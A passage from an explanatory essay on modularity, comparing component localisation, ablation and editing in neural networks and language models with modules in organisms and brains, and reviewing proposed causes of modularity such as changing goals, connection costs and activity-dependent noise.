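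Their result depended on the autoencoder's design, and an older type was more stable. Later in 2025, Song and colleagues argued that researchers should make consistency a goal. With suitable choices, they reached an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from different runs. This figure measures average similarity rather than the share of features found twice, so it can't be compared directly with the 30 per cent.

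### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tests whether the best place to change a fact in a model is the place where the model stores it. The paper locates facts by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to hold the fact.

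For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing result at a layer with how well they could replace the fact by editing that layer's feed-forward weights. Tracing gave essentially no help in choosing the layer to edit, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result for the particular fact did. They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing helped somewhat when the goal was to make the model produce the fact despite the noise, which is close to what tracing measures, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

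The two experiments measure different things. Suppose a model looks up Paris in an early layer, which adds 4 to the score for Paris. An edit to a later layer that adds 10 to the score for Rome will change the answer without altering the early layer. A label such as "the layer that stores this fact" can therefore describe a tracing experiment fairly but be a poor guide to editing. A successful edit doesn't confirm the label either, as Makelov and colleagues had also argued. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gave a stronger example, in which edits optimised at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model.

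Localisation may matter more for how robust an edit is than for whether it works at first. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues restricted training to components that look up facts, which they had identified by studying the intermediate steps of recall. Compared with edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output, these edits held up better when the format of the question changed, and the model had more difficulty relearning the removed facts. So localisation can be useful even when it doesn't predict immediate success, but the method has to suit the purpose.

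### Does instability refute a module?

Whether the same components appear again matters if a claim is about those particular components. The claim that a model's ability depends on 12 specific neurons is wrong if another 12 can do the same job, even if the model has some larger unit that is stable. A safety monitor attached to the first 12 could then miss the behaviour.

For other claims, finding different parts each time may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong unit. In the toy network with two adders, a search might return A1 on one run and A2 on the next. The two results would not overlap, although A1 and A2 together are an addition module. In the copying circuits, a more realistic case, no fixed list of connections recurred. But in every model with 160 million parameters or more, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of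 the accuracy that the core lacked.

The "wrong unit" defence can also become impossible to disprove, because a large enough unit always recurs. The whole network, for example, is stable across prompts, but it isn't a module. A description can be too broad in the same way. Almost any two language models share an algorithm if the algorithm is "find the relevant word and copy it". Anyone who makes this defence should therefore name the larger unit and test it on new data. Ablating that unit should remove the function, even where ablating the smaller parts did not, and should leave other functions intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that their circuits were necessary for copying but didn't test what else the model lost, so they have evidence for a shared mechanism but not yet for a copying module.

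## How do these components compare with modules in brains and organisms?

"Module" is as ambiguous in biology as in machine learning. Biologists generally use it for a part of an organism that is tightly integrated with respect to some process and fairly independent of the rest, so its exact meaning depends on the process.

| Kind of module | What it is | Closest test in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
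| Developmental | A part of an embryo that forms its structures largely on its own, or a signalling pathway that works independently | Run the component alone or in another network |
| Functional | A set of features that together do one physiological job | Ablate the component and measure several abilities |
| Evolutionary | A part that can change over generations without appreciably changing the rest | Retrain the component and measure what else changes |

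The definition of an evolutionary module comes from *Rethinking Causation in Cancer with Evolutionary Developmental Biology*. Biologists often look for such modules by measuring which traits vary together across individuals, but few studies of neural networks have run the corresponding test. Wang, Bhagia and Min came close to doing so when they retrained a group of EMO's experts, but they gave no figures for other subjects.

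### One beak, several answers

The beak of a Darwin's finch is a single functional module, because the bird cracks seeds with the whole beak, but its length and depth belong to different developmental modules. Abzhanov and colleagues (2004, 2006) found that one genetic pathway, involving the protein calmodulin, controls the beak's length, and that a separate one, involving the protein BMP4, controls its depth.

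How independently beak length and depth can evolve depends on the species. The genetic correlation between them is 0.20 in the large cactus finch, 0.48 in the cactus finch and 0.80 in the medium ground finch. In the medium ground finch, selection for longer beaks would therefore usually make them deeper too, even though separate pathways control the two traits. Interbreeding between species may have raised some of these correlations.

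Traits that vary together do not always develop together, as *The Developmental Basis of Variational Modularity* points out. Suppose one gene lengthens all four of an animal's legs, while another lengthens the front legs and shortens the back ones by the same amount. If the two genes vary independently and equally, the front legs vary together, the back legs vary together, and the two pairs are uncorrelated. Each pair looks like a module, but both genes affect both pairs. The arithmetic is the same as for the two neurons that stored a + b and a − b. Similarly, a group of neurons can have correlated activity without any mechanism that acts on that group alone. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution*, biologists still debate whether and how the different kinds of module map onto one another.

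### Knockouts and degeneracy

The biological counterpart of ablation is a gene knockout, in which researchers disable a gene and look for what goes wrong. The results are hard to interpret because other parts of the organism may perform the disabled gene's function, and the same problem applies to neural networks. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, call a system degenerate if structurally different elements can perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that degeneracy is common at every level of biology, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for example, several different three-letter sequences specify the same amino acid.

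The toy network with two identical adders is a simpler case, because its spare part is an exact copy. Degenerate parts, by contrast, can do the same job in one situation and different jobs in another. A knockout that seems harmless in the laboratory may therefore do harm elsewhere, just as an ablation may seem harmless because the researcher tested the network on too few tasks.

*Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns against simple readings of either result. If an animal behaves normally after a knockout, researchers may conclude that the gene is unimportant or that other components have taken over. If behaviour suffers, they may conclude that the system isn't degenerate, but a degenerate system can also fail when a component is suddenly removed. Suppose a nerve cell works when two electrical currents add up to 10. One animal has currents of 7 and 3, another 4 and 6,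 and a third 0 and 10. Suddenly blocking the first current would disrupt the cell in the first two animals, even though the third animal's cell works without it. The 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained varied in a similar way, reaching perfect accuracy with components of different sizes.

Knockouts and ablations also differ in timing. Researchers often disable a gene before an animal develops, so other genes have time to adjust. Ablating part of a trained network leaves the other weights unchanged, so it is more like a sudden brain injury. Training a network without the component from the start is closer to a knockout, and *Beyond receptive fields* found that this can have a very different effect from ablation.

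Some genes harm many functions when they fail, possibly because of their position in the network. Fraser (2005) found that, in yeast, mutations in proteins that link different groups have wider effects than mutations in proteins that interact with all their partners at once. Other researchers dispute that these are distinct kinds of protein, but the result suggests that the parts connecting modules can matter more than the parts inside them. A search for components with specific effects would discard those connecting parts.

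### Eyes on wings and legs

A famous experiment on fruit flies looks like a transfer test. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, produced extra eyes on the flies' wings, legs and antennae by activating a gene called *eyeless* there. The gene gets its name from mutations that disable it, which shrink or remove the eyes.

They did not transplant an eye, or any tissue that would normally have become one. The adult parts of a fly develop from pouches of cells in the larva, called imaginal discs. Halder and colleagues made *eyeless* active in discs that would normally form other parts. Oxford University Press illustrates the method with a fly that has eye units growing from its mouthparts:

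1. Insert the gene for GAL4, a yeast protein that turns on other genes, next to a stretch of DNA that is active only in the disc for the mouthparts.
2. Insert a copy of *eyeless* next to binding sites for GAL4.
3. Breed flies with both insertions, so that *eyeless* becomes active wherever the cells make GAL4.

*eyeless* encodes a transcription factor, a protein that controls the activity of other genes. The cells of the mouthparts already had the genes for building an eye, and *eyeless* activated them. The same gene from a mouse or a squid also starts eye development in fly tissue, and the eye that forms is a fly's eye. The gene must therefore be a trigger, because the plan for the eye comes from the fly.

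The experiment is still relevant to modularity because, as Wagner and Altenberg (1996) point out, changing where *eyeless* is active preserves the relationships among the parts of the eye and changes only the eye's relationship to the rest of the body. The programme for making an eye can therefore run as a unit in several parts of the body. The gene itself is less specific to the eye, since it is also active in the developing brain.

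Directions that make a language model answer in a particular language are a closer counterpart to the gene *eyeless* than transplanted attention heads are. Adding such a direction can start a whole set of processes already present elsewhere in the model. Calling a direction a "French module" because it makes the model write French would therefore be the same mistake as calling *eyeless* an eye because it starts eye development.

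Biology has closer equivalents of a transplant. According to *The Core Concepts, Competencies, and Grand Challenges of Comparative Vertebrate Anatomy*, a developmental module moved to a dish, or to another place on the embryo, generally keeps developing as a unit. Researchers can also take a stretch of RNA that folds into a certain shape, insert it into a random sequence, and check whether it still folds the same way. Stretches from evolved RNA keep their shape more often than stretches from random RNA that originally folded into the same shape. Like the comparison with an untrained network, this control separates what evolution added from what any sequence of that shape would do.

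### Faces and language in the brain

The fusiform face area is a patch on the underside of the human brain. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) identified it from brain scans in which it responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. These scans are evidence of selectivity, but causal evidence comes mainly from people with brain damage. *Neural computations in prosopagnosia* studies a patient known as PS, who lost the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but had no general problem with objects. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997) described a man who recognised faces well but had great difficulty with objects.

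These two patients form a double dissociation between tasks, but they don't show that the fusiform face area is the module for faces. Rossion and colleagues (2003) found that PS's injury had spared this area in her right hemisphere, where it still responded to faces. The area isn't enough for recognising faces without the regions she had lost.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether areas that respond to faces process them differently from other objects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained artificial networks to predict the activity of different brain areas. The network fitted to the fusiform face area was the best at telling faces apart, but the paper describes such areas as general filters with strong preferences. In macaques, *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that face cells begin with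 a code that suits objects in general and, a fraction of a second later, switch together to one that is specific to faces. If so, their specialisation changes over time, much as it changed from step to step in the small modular networks of Béna and Goodman.

The evidence for a specialised language network in the brain is stronger in one respect, because researchers have tested whether the network also responds during many other tasks. The network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located it in each person separately by comparing brain responses to sentences and to strings of invented words. AlKhamissi and colleagues later applied the same comparison to language models. Most of these brain areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, music or tests of working memory.

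Brain damage again provides the causal evidence. Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language. They had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence such as "the man killed the lion", yet they could solve subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. Woolgar and colleagues (2018) examined 80 patients and found that damage to a network that is active in many demanding tasks predicted losses in abstract problem-solving, but damage to the language network did not. Adults can evidently reason without much of the language network, although this doesn't show that they could have learned arithmetic without language.

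### The case from neural reuse

*Neural reuse* (Michael Anderson, 2010) argues that the brain commonly puts existing circuits to new uses while keeping their original ones. Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments covering eleven kinds of task, including language, attention, memory and movement. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. On this view, each region performs some basic operation and abilities differ in how they combine regions, so it's a mistake to look for one region per ability.

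The number nine depends on the size of the regions. A large region can contain several small specialised ones, and averaging over people blurs them further because their locations vary from person to person. Fedorenko and colleagues located the language areas in each person to avoid this blurring. The size of the unit also matters in mixture-of-experts models, where whole experts look mixed but the neurons inside them are more specialised. Activity in a region during a task doesn't show that the task needs the region, and the same is true of neurons in a language model.

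Still, the idea of reuse doesn't depend on the exact count, and the evidence for it from artificial networks is mixed. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses most of the same attention heads for two different tasks, and the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues separated tasks only when the computations differed. Both results fit reuse, but the networks of Csordás and colleagues are evidence against it because they learned the same addition twice. Evolution may favour reuse more strongly than training does, because it has to build new abilities from an existing brain, whereas a network with spare weights can easily learn a second copy.

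### Networks trained on faces and objects

The most direct comparison between brains and artificial networks concerns faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained some image networks to identify faces, some to name objects, and some to do both. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other, so the two tasks seem to need different features of the image.

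In the networks trained on both face and object recognition, Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters in a layer by how much each task depended on them. Removing the highest-ranked filters for either task mainly harmed that task. This separation appeared in the later layers, while the early ones served both tasks. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* compares this with the brain, where the early steps of recognising a face also rely on general visual machinery.

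Nobody had designed any part of these networks for faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, concludes that the brain has a separate system for faces because that is what an optimised solution looks like. The experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that optimisation is enough to produce such a separation in this kind of network. It can't show that the human face area arose this way, whether through evolution or through a child's experience.

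Hod and colleagues removed clusters of neurons from image networks and found that this did not particularly harm recognition of specific classes. Dobs and colleagues may have got a different result because they chose filters by their effect on a task, whereas Hod and colleagues grouped neurons by their connections or activity. The two tasks that Dobs and colleagues compared, telling faces apart and telling objects such as chairs and dogs apart, also differ more than two classes in a single task do.

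Dobs and colleagues trained their networks with separate labels for faces and objects, which might have encouraged the split. But labels don't seem to be essential, because networks trained without them on natural images also develop units that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and removing different groups of these units impairs different kinds of recognition.

Selectivity for faces is much weaker evidence of a shared solution, because it can appear without any learning. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly permuted the weights of AlexNet, an image network, and showed it faces and 15 other kinds of image. Some units in its last convolutional layer still preferred faces. A comparison with brains should therefore include an untrained network and test what the units do as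 well as what they respond to.

### Have brains and language models converged?

In biology, convergence means that similar features arose independently under similar pressures, as wings did in birds and bats. Language models and brains may seem to have converged on the same organisation, because the four groups of tasks that Han and colleagues found in the models match four domains from neuroscience.

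This match is less impressive than it sounds, because Han and colleagues chose their tasks to represent those domains and set an algorithm to find four groups. The neurons could still have failed to follow the domains, so the result isn't circular. But it shows only that categories from neuroscience fit these models, not that they fit better than other categories would. A set of tasks that also covered translation, chess, geography and spelling might divide into different groups.

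Models and brains are not fully independent either, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Human writing comes in kinds such as code, novels and textbooks, and a model that learned to separate these could for that reason alone resemble the brains of the people who wrote the text. This objection applies less to the face networks, although people chose and labelled the pictures used to train them.

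The resemblance is also coarse. The human language network responds to word meanings as well as grammar, whereas most of Han and colleagues' language tasks test agreement. A brain area is a continuous patch of tissue, while the neurons for one ability in a language model are scattered. This difference may not affect function, but any explanation of modularity that relies on physical distance can't apply to both.

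A stronger test would use tasks for which the rival explanations predict different groups. If text alone causes the separation, sums written in words should share more neurons with ordinary prose than with sums written in digits. Han and colleagues found considerable overlap between the two kinds of sum, which favours computation over wording as the explanation in that case. A wider test would use many such tasks, chosen without reference to the brain, and the number of groups would be determined by the algorithm.

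The evidence so far supports the view that tasks needing different computations tend to end up with partly separate components in both neural networks and brains. We don't yet know whether language models and brains also divide abilities in the same places.

### What could cause modularity?

Even a task with obvious parts doesn't guarantee a modular solution. Kashtan and Alon (2005) simulated the evolution of circuits built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The goal was to compute

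(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

from four inputs. Random mutation and selection took about 9,000 generations on average to produce a circuit that worked, and the circuits weren't modular, although the formula has two separate XORs. Kashtan and Alon then repeatedly switched the goal between this formula and the same one with OR in place of AND. The circuits that evolved had a separate part for each XOR, and two mutations were enough to adapt them to the other goal.

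This works only if the goals share subproblems. Here both goals need the same two XORs, so a circuit that computes each XOR separately can keep those parts and change only how it combines their outputs.

A second proposed cause is pressure to have fewer connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina. Networks selected only for correct answers stayed largely non-modular, while those also selected for fewer connections became much more modular, even though the goal never changed. Brains are under similar pressure because nerve fibres take up space and use energy.

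Modules may also form because they reduce interference. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated networks of genes that regulate one another. When they selected for new patterns of gene activity in particular parts of the body, the networks became more modular as a by-product, apparently because separate groups of genes disturbed each other less. Some modularity may arise without any benefit. In simulations, repeatedly copying genes and changing a few of each copy's interactions can produce modular networks, although only within a narrow range of rates.

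### Noise that grows with activity

The firing of real neurons varies more when they are more active. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether noise of this kind could make artificial networks modular. Their networks had three hidden layers of 32 units and learned four independent functions, each from one input to one output. During training they added random noise to each activation h, with a variance of

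σ²|h|<sup>α</sup>

where σ was 0.1. The noise is the same for every neuron if α is 0 (additive noise), and grows with activity if α is 1 (Poisson noise) or 2 (multiplicative noise). The networks developed four separate channels with Poisson and multiplicative noise, but not with additive noise or with none.

For noise in a single hidden layer, the expected extra squared error is

ΔL = σ² Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖w<sub>i</sub>‖² |h<sub>i</sub>|<sup>α</sup>

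where ‖w<sub>i</sub>‖ is the length of neuron i's outgoing weight vector. The earlier two-neuron example shows what this penalises. Suppose a is 6 and b is 0, and compare a layer that stores them in separate neurons with one that stores (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2:

| Noise | Extra error, separate neurons | Extra error, mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Poisson (α = 1) | 0.06 | 0.085 |
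| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With Poisson noise, the penalty is about 40 per cent higher when the signals are mixed. Keeping them separate has this advantage only if they are not both large at the same time. If a and b were both 6, mixing would have the lower penalty. Qian and colleagues did find modules in linear networks trained with Poisson noise when only one input at a time was active. Multiplicative noise made no difference in a linear network, as the table suggests, but it produced modules in networks with ReLU-like neurons.

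They then replaced the noise with a penalty of the same form as ΔL, summed over the layers, and again obtained modular networks. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, didn't produce modular networks. Additive noise amounts to the same penalty as weight decay, and neither changes when a rotation mixes the signals. Dropout did produce modular networks when it switched off each neuron with a probability of 0.05, because silencing an active neuron causes a larger disturbance than silencing a quiet one.

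The networks needed a lot of data to find the modules. Qian and colleagues estimate that if learning one function takes m examples, discovering D separate functions takes on the order of D·m<sup>D</sup> examples. With m at 10, that is about 200 examples for two functions and 40,000 for four. A network told in advance that the functions are separate could learn them from about 10, because it could use each example to learn all the functions at once.

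Networks with separate channels built in also generalised better. Qian and colleagues trained one on two opposite quarters of a circle. Unlike fully connected networks, it usually predicted the right values in the other two quarters. In two or three runs out of 20, it instead learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well. They suggest that the search for useful divisions happens during evolution, so that animals can develop with them already in place.

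### Which of these pressures act on trained networks?

Language model training usually has little in common with the changing goals that Kashtan and Alon used. In pretraining, batches mix many kinds of text, and the goal is always to predict the next token. Later fine-tuning changes the goal, but developers rarely alternate between goals that share subgoals.

Training also mostly lacks a penalty for connections. Standard training does not penalise long connections, and weight decay shrinks weights without favouring separate groups. Pruning does limit the number of connections, but developers usually apply it after the network has learned its task, too late to shape learning as selection did in Clune and colleagues' experiments.

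Some networks are trained with dropout, but it may raise their modularity partly by making neurons redundant. Qian and colleagues used a task made of four independent functions, and language doesn't divide so cleanly. Many developers of large language models also don't use dropout in the main training run, so it can't be a general explanation for the specialised neurons in those models.

Interference between tasks is a more plausible cause of modularity. A language model uses the same weights for arithmetic, grammar and stories, and a change that helps one can harm another. Separate neurons would reduce this interference, and the face and object networks show that separation can emerge when two tasks need different features. Mixture-of-experts models have a further reason to separate tasks, because only a few experts can process each token, although load balancing partly counteracts this.

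A large model also has room to store many functions without much conflict, which could weaken the pressure to separate them. Han and colleagues studied finished models, so their results can't distinguish interference from other causes. An experiment could train models of different widths on the same mixture of tasks and measure how much the tasks' neurons overlap throughout training. If interference drives the separation, tasks whose updates conflict most should separate first, and the effect should be strongest in the narrowest models that can still learn all the tasks.
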